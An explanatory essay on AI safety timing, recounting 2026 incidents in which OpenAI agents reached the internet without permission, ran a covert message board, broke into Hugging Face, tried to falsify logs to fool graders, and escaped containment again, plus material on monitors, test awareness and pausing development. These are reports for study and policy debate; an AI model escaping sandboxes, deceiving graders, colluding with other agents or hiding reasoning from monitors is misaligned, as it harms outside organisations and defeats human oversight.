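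In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he allows that human science could solve alignment with 100 years and unlimited retries. He worries that first methods are usually poor. For decades, most neural networks used a complicated function called a sigmoid to turn a neuron's input into its output. Researchers eventually found that a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked far better. They could take decades over it because a bad choice of function only made the networks worse.

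Another commenter uses an asteroid to show when a second attempt is possible. If people can send a rocket to deflect it, see whether that worked and send another, the number of attempts they get before it arrives depends on how fast they work. If they build a shield close to Earth, only the asteroid's arrival will test it. Many AI safety measures resemble the rocket for most of their development, because developers can test them on weaker systems and improve them, but a measure meant to stop a superintelligence that is trying to escape resembles the shield.

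One commenter describes the whole argument as a race between how quickly a system goes off course and how quickly people can correct it. Viking 1 lost its only means of correction, nobody saw that Mars Observer was going wrong until too late, and France misjudged both speeds. In the earlier example from the fault-counting model, progress added five faults every four months and the number settled at ten. If the system then blocked all correction while progress continued, it would have 25 faults a year later. Better repair methods would not help, because nobody could apply them.

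The commenter from the AI Futures Project expects several critical tries instead of one, because each generation of AI would build the next. If there were only one, and its builders were about as over-optimistic as people usually are, the commenter would guess that it had a two-in-three chance of success. Two independent tries with those odds would both succeed only four times in nine, so the overall effort may fail even if each try has a fairly good chance. Accounting for secrecy, poor understanding and competition between companies, the commenter guesses that the chance of failure is 80% or 90% if developers keep racing.

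The same commenter suggests two ways of improving the odds. Very realistic tests that systems can't recognize as tests would make the dangerous situation less new. Monitoring and several layers of protection could make a failure survivable. Both would make a critical try more like ordinary engineering, without requiring developers to get everything right from theory. But developers would need to have the tests and protections ready before they build the first system that could resist correction.

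People may also find a fault and leave it in place. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had worked out before the Chernobyl disaster how a reactor of that type could explode in those circumstances, and had described it in classified reports. Officials considered the technical fix too expensive for such a risk, so the manuals told operators to avoid the dangerous conditions, but the control system did not display a key number they needed to do so. Similarly, in several of the AI Futures Project's war games, the AI systems told their companies' chief executives that they couldn't reliably align the next generation and needed more time, but the executives went ahead because they feared that competitors would overtake them.

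## How well has finding and correcting faults worked so far?

OpenAI also left a known fault unfixed. In late May 2026, one of its teams saw an AI agent exchanging messages with other agents on an internal system and using the internet without permission. The company's incident responders did not learn how serious this was. About six weeks later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

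The incidents of 2026 are the closest thing so far to a test of the reset argument. OpenAI had copies of its models and logs of their reasoning, and it could stop the models at any time, so the incidents show how well correction works when developers have most of the advantages claimed in the argument.

### From an impossible task to a break-in

OpenAI's August technical report traces the fault to training. On 8 May, OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which relied on online files when the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to get onto the internet and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on a shared internal service, asking any other agent that had a certain missing file to upload it. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet and were using the service as a message board.

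Training reinforced this behaviour because an agent that cheated successfully got the same kind of reward as one that did the work. OpenAI later reviewed the logs of a training run that contributed to the main model in the break-in. It found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and increasingly shared information with each other when they were supposed to be working alone.

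The break-in happened during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and relied on isolation to contain them. Tens of thousands of agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 of them found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

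Impossible tasks were again a major cause. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the answer they needed to pass the test, but believed that the grading software would also check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

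The agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning, so this was not a treacherous turn. Some refused to take part because they thought the attack was unethical. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on a real company's systems, but went ahead after another agent told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists four causes: this readiness to adopt other agents' goals, cheating for reward, persistence at impossible tasks and unauthorised communication.

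### A repair that lasted two days

OpenAI had several chances to stop this before July. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the service they were using as a message board. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the service to communicate, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents then used the service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's report describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

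On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' access, closed the route they had used to take control and started a rebuilt version. This also wiped the message board. Hacking tests restarted on 7 July. In the first minutes of 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again by another route. By that evening they had a new message board.

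This correction cycle was complete and very quick, but it repaired only the service. The models still tended to look for a way out when a task seemed impossible, and the test still contained impossible tasks, so closing one way out only meant that they had to find another.

OpenAI went further in the second round. After a new alert on 19 July, it shut down the test, then the models involved, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. It also locked away the saved checkpoints. People who favour waiting have this kind of control in mind, and it worked, though not instantly. About five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the test, and in that time agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research computing clusters. On 29 July, six days after staff had reported that every copy of the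 models was off, they found one more checkpoint still running.

The July incident is also a real example of damage that a reset does not undo. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the shared service and used it to regain administrator control. Restoring an older checkpoint of the first model would not have prevented this.

### How long the faults went uncorrected

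| What happened at OpenAI | Began | First noticed | First action to stop it | Days from start to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages | 12 May | Late May | 5 July | 54 |
| Agents reach the internet | 26 May | Late May | 5 July | 40 |
| Agents take over the shared service | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | 9 |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 19 July | 8 |
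| An agent in training reaches the internet | 20 September | 20 September | 20 September | 0 |

In the first three rows, most of the delay came after somebody had noticed the fault. A team saw the messages in late May, about two weeks after they began, and OpenAI cleared the board about 40 days later. The window for trial and error described earlier had opened, but nobody used it.

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, and it had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, after investigating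 an unrelated alert.

Other cases took longer to discover. OpenAI's agents accessed a Medicare portal in June and the company learned of it in August, a delay of one to three months. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The earliest breach therefore went undetected for at most three to four months, and for less if Anthropic knew before it told the public. Anthropic then halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September, but it may have happened before these changes, so the report doesn't show that the fault returned.

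These delays are long compared with the pace of new models. For example, Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training two months or less apart on average. At that pace, a fault that goes uncorrected for 54 days can still be active when the next model is nearly ready.

At OpenAI, the delay in repairing a fault let it shape a new model. The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model.

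### What changed in August and September

OpenAI made larger changes after July. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). That run restarted on 28 August, according to the company's later post *Path to Astra*.

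OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring, which checks models' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. Before July, it had monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the break-in happened. The monitors are now meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would have cut the five and a half hours of 19 July to about one. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

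OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote their intentions plainly. But OpenAI also says it used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour for its investigation. If the monitors now in use share those improvements, their success on the July logs is weaker evidence of how well they would detect a new kind of fault.

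A fairer test came on 20 September, when an agent in training used a configuration error to reach the internet and contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI had cut many of the connections that agents might use to escape, but had kept some for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company stopped the training run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools.

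So a kind of fault that OpenAI had tried to fix in July and August returned two months later by a different route. But OpenAI had improved far more at responding to faults than at preventing them. This time it acted the same day, compared with 40 days in spring, and the known harm was much smaller.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of its training environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access. They also escaped from isolated machines, reached the live internet and communicated between environments that should have been separate. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the problems it had found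 and restarted training on 1 October, this time without internet access.

OpenAI completed three rounds of repair between 5 July and 1 October, taking about a month for each, which is faster than the three- or four-month cycles assumed in earlier sections. But those rounds mostly repaired the systems around the models, where engineers can test a change within hours. Changing what a model tends to do requires further training and then enough testing to see whether the change lasts.

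There is little outside evidence about OpenAI's repairs. METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI had been reviewing old activity since July and had by then told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The few incidents that made the news were therefore only part of what had happened.

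### Can anyone read all the evidence?

METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and the messages on the board. Reading the 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would take one person nearly 15 working weeks, not counting the agent records, which are much longer. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

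Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions because they thought the grader would read them. METR found that agents had succeeded in about 7% of the records it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, and that it found little sign of agents trying to deceive human reviewers. METR and OpenAI may be describing different copies of the records. Either way, some agents were already trying to mislead an automatic grader, though they did it to pass a test and explained it in writing as they went.

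According to The Decoder, METR also proposes that independent investigators find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned changes would reliably remove the cause. METR's own investigation in July and August did not cover OpenAI's repairs, so outsiders still know much more about what the agents did than about whether the retraining worked.

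### Faults caught before release

One case looks more like the reset argument's ideal, because OpenAI staff found a dangerous fault in a model and acted on it before customers had the model. The company planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI shelved the release, Reuters reported in September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

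This was a success for testing, but it doesn't show that OpenAI can correct the fault. OpenAI had said in August that it was training its next models to keep to their original task and permissions, even after they discovered new tools or met persuasive agents. GPT-6.1 Astra's fault sounds like the problem that training was meant to prevent. If it is, either the training had not been applied to this model or it had not worked well enough.

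Keeping a faulty model from customers would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, since the main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Models in training can be less safe than released ones because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes, they may not have finished their safety training. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated containment during research as a layer of protection separate from the safeguards on released products.

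Those safeguards do appear to help. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, a change that takes little effort. Still, a hundredfold cut would leave seven attackers out of 700, and even a few may matter, since the July message board grew from a single agent's request for help.

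### Repairs by automated researchers

The best evidence that developers can correct models themselves comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an experiment from the Anthropic Fellows Program in which AI systems were asked to fix ten faults in a model. The faults included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to prompts designed to get round the model's rules. The systems proposed training methods and data that would improve several safety scores at once without much damage to the model's general abilities.

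The AI researchers' best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. The improvement also appeared in longer test conversations and on a benchmark the AI researchers had not trained against, so the model had not simply learned to pass the original tests. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to design a method for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the best AI ones. Giving the AI researchers the humans' ideas as a starting point did not help.

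The contest was uneven because it compared the best of the AI researchers' methods with methods that people had to devise in one go. If one idea in ten works very well, a single attempt has a 10% chance of finding such an idea, and 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance. The result doesn't show that the AI researchers have better judgement than people with months to experiment. But the ability to try many ideas quickly is still valuable, because it shortens the repair part of a correction cycle.

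The title's "well-characterized" is an important limit, because these faults already had public benchmarks. The AI researchers knew what to fix and could measure whether they had fixed it. In May 2026, OpenAI had no test for agents that set up a secret message board and attack another company, and it wrote one after the attack. Automated researchers might have repaired that fault quickly once the test existed, but they would not have shortened the weeks in which nobody understood there was a fault.

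*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to check, such as judging whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe. AI systems doing this work could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, even if they are not trying to sabotage it. Developers would then build the next model wrongly believing they had aligned it. If the AI systems failed to find a solution, developers would at least know they had a problem.

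### How the five premises fared

The best-supported premise is that developers can stop and restore their systems. OpenAI did so in July and again in September. Careful engineering can solve problems like the forgotten checkpoint and the leftovers on the shared service, at least while the systems don't resist being shut down.

There is also fair evidence that faults show while the damage is small. Agents asked for missing files in May, took over an internal service in June and attacked another company in July, so developers saw milder versions of the worst behaviour before it happened. They failed to act on these warnings, but better procedures can improve how they respond, and the September response suggests that they already have. However, these faults were visible because the models barely tried to hide them from people. As the previous section explained, models are getting better at recognising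 tests, and a model that had a reason to deceive its developers might not write its plans where they could read them.

The premise that early systems will be weak is less reassuring than it was. According to METR, 1,200 copies of a model, working as agents, together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Testing a single copy would not have revealed what the group could do.

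The record is weakest on whether corrections carry over. The July repair lasted two days, agents escaped again in September, and GPT-6.1 Astra apparently still had trouble keeping within its limits. The automated-researcher study is more encouraging, but the largest jump it tested was to a model 4.7 times the size, and size is only a rough guide to ability. Davidson's central estimate was that moving from his 20% threshold to his 100% threshold would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute, and superintelligence would be further away than that.

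Three repairs in 88 days is an encouraging sign that there will be time for enough correction cycles, but OpenAI paused much of its most advanced work to make the second and third. The number of cycles a developer can complete therefore depends on its willingness to pause as well as on how fast its engineers work.

Even a perfect record with these models would be limited evidence about superintelligent ones. Suppose, generously, that each of the 100 organisations OpenAI notified represents an independent incident, and that none led to a catastrophe. At the 95% confidence level, the chance of catastrophe per incident could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, another 100 incidents would probably include at least one catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that future incidents resemble past ones, which would no longer be true if the systems became able to hide their faults or prevent people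 from shutting them down.

One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. That is a personal view, and the September escape shows that milder warnings were still coming. But a drop in detected incidents in 2027 could mean either that the repairs were working or that the models had become better at avoiding detection.

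## Should safety work start now or wait for more capable systems?

Waiting for more capable systems helps safety researchers learn which behaviours they need to address. For example, researchers can now write a test for the behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, because they have the agents' logs. Nobody could have written that test in 2014. Waiting also has a drawback, because some safety work takes years no matter how many people work on it, and forecasters disagree about how many years remain.

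### What researchers gain by waiting

Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* calls the problem with early work "nearsightedness". Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may learn that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway, or that she could have worked faster with later tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

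Later researchers may also have far more help. If a company can run millions of copies of a human-level AI, those copies could do more alignment research in a month than today's small field does in a year. On this view, alignment research done now adds little, because AI will soon be able to do the same work much faster.

Early safety work can shorten the time available. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as an alignment technique that Christiano helped to introduce. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, credits it with making the public release of chatbots possible, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's “dangerous moment”*. Christiano expects the technique to break down at some point as AI improves. If he is right, it helped to speed up the AI industry but can't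 make the industry's later systems safe.

### What they lose

Ord also gave reasons to start early. The sooner people change direction or learn a skill they will use for years, the more valuable it is. Some early work also leads to much more work later, and he guessed that an hour spent recruiting others to the cause might eventually produce a hundred hours of labour. He therefore proposed spending the next decade mostly on choosing priorities and building up people and money, then doing more research on specific risks.

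That decade ended in 2024, so Ord's schedule now favours direct research. The estimates have also changed since he wrote, when surveys put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. A field that grows 20% a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years, but only 1.7 times as large in three. Recruitment helps much less if the new recruits have barely finished training when the work is due.

Ord's last reason for starting early was "serial depth": some research consists of steps that must be done in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper. He was less sure of this than of anything else in the essay, because the business examples he knew suggested lead times of a couple of years at most. A delay that short hardly mattered in 2014, but it is longer than the time left for someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027.

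Political work has the same difficulty, because people and institutions don't speed up when technology does. In their paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

They accept that an aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that an intelligence explosion brings, but they think a few solutions are feasible only if people work on them beforehand, such as agreements to share power after AGI and reforms of slow-moving institutions. One reason to expect this of power-sharing is that a country that doesn't know whether it will be ahead has some interest in limiting whoever is, and it loses that interest once it knows it has won.

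MacAskill and Moorhouse also concede much of the argument from nearsightedness. Even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have come close to foreseeing many of the major developments that followed, so a detailed plan for each would have been mostly wasted. Their suggestions are therefore quite general, such as spreading data centres across several democracies and making it easier for governments to use advanced AI tools.

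Designs also become harder to change over time. Developers can still decide whether a model should reason in text that people can read. If customers, chips and software come to depend on a faster design whose reasoning nobody can read, the company will have to rebuild its business to act on a safety team's objections.

### George and Byrnes

Dileep George, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the optimistic view in *Dileep George* (2024), an interview on the podcast The Trajectory. He expects people to notice and adapt to the problems AI causes as it gradually develops.

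Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who predicts a sudden shift to brain-like AI, replied to George in detail. Both expect the most powerful AI to use something like the learning algorithm of the human cortex, not today's language models. George wants to find out how that algorithm works. Byrnes wants people to find out first how to give such an AI motives people would find acceptable, and he cares more about the order of the two discoveries than about when either happens. He thinks studying the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply drives such as hunger and the wish for company, is more likely to show how to do this than studying the cortex.

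Byrnes's main argument against adapting later is that people may not pay attention in time. A new kind of algorithm attracts little interest while it does worse than existing products. By the time it does well enough to alarm anyone, most of the research will be done, and the chips and software built for language models will be ready to run it. He thinks there might be a couple of years between alarm and danger, or no time at all. Even a couple of years could be too short for a government to respond.

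He also doubts that people would use the interval well, because early in the covid pandemic the American government stopped scientists from testing people for the virus. He also warns that alignment might take a long time even with plenty of trial and error. One approach he considers might require a map of the connections in a human brain, which looks decades away.

The argument about attention fits an obscure new algorithm much better than it fits language models, which already get wide attention. The point about using time badly has held up better. OpenAI took about 40 days to act on its agents' forbidden messages in the spring, though it reacted within a day in September. George is right that people adapt, but his view also requires them to adapt before a fault becomes irreversible, which gradual development doesn't guarantee.

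Nearsightedness is a risk for Byrnes too. His work on brain-like motives may turn out to be of little use if language models lead to superintelligence first, which he admits he can't rule out.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety project takes a team three years at today's pace, and AI reaches human level in two years. Takeoff from human level to superintelligence then lasts six months, two years or ten years, with invented probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. If the team starts now, it has two and a half, four or twelve years before superintelligence.

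If the team starts now and AI never speeds it up, it finishes in time in 70% of cases, failing only when takeoff takes six months. If it waits for human-level AI and works at the same pace, it needs the ten-year takeoff, so it finishes in 30% of cases. Help from AI after the threshold improves both figures:

| Pace after human-level AI arrives | Start at the threshold | Start now | Start now, but half the early work is useless |
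|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Twice as fast | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Four times as fast | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Six times as fast | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At double pace, the team succeeds 100% of the time, but in the shortest takeoff it has no time to spare. It has one year of work left at the threshold and finishes on the last day of the six months. If it has wasted even a week of its early work, it fails in that case and does no better than a team that waited. At quadruple pace, it can waste half of its early work and still succeed every time.

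Starting now never does worse than waiting in the table, because the table leaves out the cost of early work. Once that cost is counted, waiting can be better. Suppose the team has money for only two years of work. If it starts now, the money runs out at the threshold with a third of the project unfinished, and the team never completes it. If it waits until the threshold and then works twice as fast, it needs a year and a half and finishes in 70% of cases.

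Waiting also makes sense when there is time to spare. If human-level AI is six years away instead of two, the team can spend three years learning what the systems will look like and still finish by the threshold. And if AI will make the work at least six times faster, the team loses nothing by waiting in any of these cases. But the team has to choose before it knows how much AI will speed up the work or how long takeoff will last.

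Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, proposes a sensible test for plans made under this uncertainty. A plan is bad if it depends on having more time than a 2027 superintelligence would allow, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. A team with two years of funding could pass by spending some of it now on the work that would take longest and saving the rest.

### Leaving the work to AI

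How much AI speeds up a project depends on the kind of work involved. Suppose a three-year project consists of two years of thinking and programming and one year of observing how systems behave in real use. If AI does the first part ten times as fast but can't speed up the second, the project takes about 14 months, which is too long for a six-month takeoff. But if the team does the year of observation before the threshold, and its findings still apply to the new systems, AI can finish the rest in about ten weeks.

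*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* places a lot of hope in automated alignment research, since human researchers are scarce and slow, but argues that the time available still matters when AI systems do most or all of the work. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him.

Someone also has to check the results. Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow, and will have to use AI systems to review other AI systems. This raises Good's problem again, because the reviewing systems would have to be docile enough to help people keep AI under control.

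People can prepare some of the grounds for judging an AI's alignment research in advance. They can collect alignment problems whose answers they know, plant faults in models to see whether an automated researcher reports them honestly, and decide what evidence would make them reject its work. The automated researchers at Anthropic succeeded on faults for which benchmarks already existed. A company that plans to leave alignment to AI therefore has a lot to do first, and it can't leave all of that work to the AI it is trying to check.

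### Which work pays when

Theoretical safety work gains most from an early start because it can take many steps and doesn't depend on a particular model. According to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving, experiments on frontier models can only approximate superintelligence with less capable systems. Researchers need some way to connect the systems they have tested with those they haven't, and a good theory might provide it if its assumptions hold for both.

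Any single theory will probably fail. The Alignment Research Center is working on a theoretical fallback in case present methods fail completely, and BetaKit reports that Christiano, who leads the center, puts the fallback's chance of success nearer 10% than 50%. Five independent projects with a 10% chance each would have a 41% chance of producing at least one success. A funder can pay for all five at once, but if each needs four years, the extra money won't produce a result in one year.

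Tests and monitoring need to exist before the systems they are meant for, but they also become less useful over time. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra identified that it was in a test about half the time. When researchers told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. A test written in 2024 may be nearly useless by now. Complete logs, staff who know how to read them, and the authority to stop a run at night remain useful, so it makes sense to put those in place now and keep replacing the tests.

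Protecting a model's parameters from theft is useful whatever the model turns out to be like. It also takes a long time, since companies have to vet staff and redesign data centres, so engineers can't add it in the week when a dangerous model finishes training. Mowshowitz, in his post on Christiano's interview, writes that it seems impossible to protect a model from a hostile state once it runs on the big cloud services across much of the world. A company has a better chance of protecting a model it keeps to itself.

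Law is even slower. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, calls a treaty between the United States and China a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. Harris predicts in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the two presidents will make a deal only after an AI incident kills people. He adds that nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped. If he is right about the politics, the chance for a deal may come suddenly and not last, so the verification tools have to be built beforehand, even though they will look like a waste of money until they are needed. Irving concludes that alignment researchers now add less inside AI companies than they would in government or at independent nonprofits.

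Safety work that fixes problems in one architecture has the strongest case for waiting. A patch that stops a particular language model from cheating on a particular kind of task may be useless two models later, and a much better AI might find the next patch in an afternoon. Developers still have to fix the systems they sell, but a researcher who wants to reduce the risk from superintelligence should prefer to learn why the model cheated, since the explanation may stay useful for longer than the patch.

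### Proposals to buy time

Besides starting safety work earlier, another way to allow more time for it is to slow AI development, and in 2026 making that possible became a serious proposal inside the AI companies. Fist and Khan report in *Should we “pace” AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter on pacing AI development, and that the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted in support. The letter, which Jack Clark of Anthropic has reprinted, argues that the world "may need the option to buy time" but lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. The signatories asked governments to help build those tools but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

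Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his position had hardened because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants to slow development without stopping it, and believes that even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

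His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of permanent access its employees have, so they could check training as well as finished models. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would need government support to be legal. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

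In the worked example, an extra year before human-level AI raises the chance of finishing from 70% to 100% for a team that starts now without AI help, but doesn't help a team that waits for human-level AI. An extra year after human-level AI raises both teams' chances from 70% to 100%, with the team that waited working at double pace. A later pause looks better because researchers can work with the real systems and have AI help.

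Kokotajlo's "Plan A" follows this logic. Under it, AI development would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top experts in everything. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Meanwhile, countries would limit growth to one doubling a year by trading permits for computing power. Kokotajlo doesn't expect people to solve the problems in time.

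Christiano wants developers to slow down sooner. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano called in November for companies to pause progress in frontier algorithms until their security and alignment work catches up. Christiano thinks that if developers go ahead at full speed, the risk of losing control of AI within a year is significantly more than 10%. He doesn't want to save the pause for later because a company that stops with a very dangerous model on its servers may have it stolen by someone less careful. The company would then be in a close race and couldn't risk stopping. As Christiano and Wiblin present the idea, developers should slow down now until they have the security and governance to slow down sharply later.

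That challenges the arithmetic above, which assumed that a company could hold a human-level system for a year. If it can't, a year before the threshold is worth more than a year after it, provided companies spend much of that earlier year on security. The choice between Kokotajlo's timing and Christiano's depends largely on how soon a company could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its most valuable model.

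*An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for gaining time by slowing AI progress rather than halting it. At half speed, two years of progress take four, and safety researchers keep getting slightly better models to test their methods on. A full halt would give them more time to make repairs on a fixed set of models, but it wouldn't show them whether those repairs also work on better models.

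### The objections

Competition is the most obvious obstacle. Rodriguez points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and best researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if everyone would be safer. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares this to the pressure on Boeing to catch up with Airbus, which led Boeing to hide the limitations of the 737 Max and resulted in many deaths. Anthropic and OpenAI are both competing for market share ahead of stock-market listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

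On the other hand, Irving thinks that fewer than ten chief executives and political leaders could slow frontier development substantially if they agreed to. According to the Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%.

China's share is large enough to complicate a slowdown. President Trump has rejected one for fear of losing ground to China, and Amodei agrees that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. Amodei wants tighter limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against model theft. These measures would make it safer for American companies to slow down, but they give China little reason to join the third step of his plan, since joining would mean agreeing to stay behind. Mowshowitz thinks theft is the real danger, and that people worry far too much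 about rivals catching up through their own efforts during a pause.

Others doubt that anyone could enforce a speed limit. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to a pause. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress is hard to apply, which supports his argument. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading companies have set capability thresholds for extra caution, but they share no common benchmark. A limit on a training run's computing power would be easier to check than one on algorithmic progress, which can consist of an idea in somebody's head. Christiano's version of the pause therefore targets what may be the most dangerous part of the loop and the hardest to inspect.

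Delay also means that people die whom superintelligence might have saved. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that went well might prevent most of those deaths. If it cut everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, average remaining life would rise from about 40 years to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy even with up to a 97% chance that it killed everyone. That maximum depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success raised remaining life to only 60 years, the maximum would fall to 33%.

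The more useful part of his paper asks how long to wait if safety work reduces the risk. A year's delay costs the lives of those who die in the meantime, about 2.5% of people on his assumptions, and gains whatever the risk falls by. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a constant fraction each year. Counting only years of life for people now alive, the best delays are roughly these:

| Yearly fall, as a share of the remaining risk | Best delay |
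|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2 years and 7 months |
| 90% | 15 months |

In most of the scenarios he models, Bostrom finds that the best delay is at most a few years, and often that developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Waiting is pointless if safety work progresses slowly, and if it progresses very fast, the wait need not be long. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

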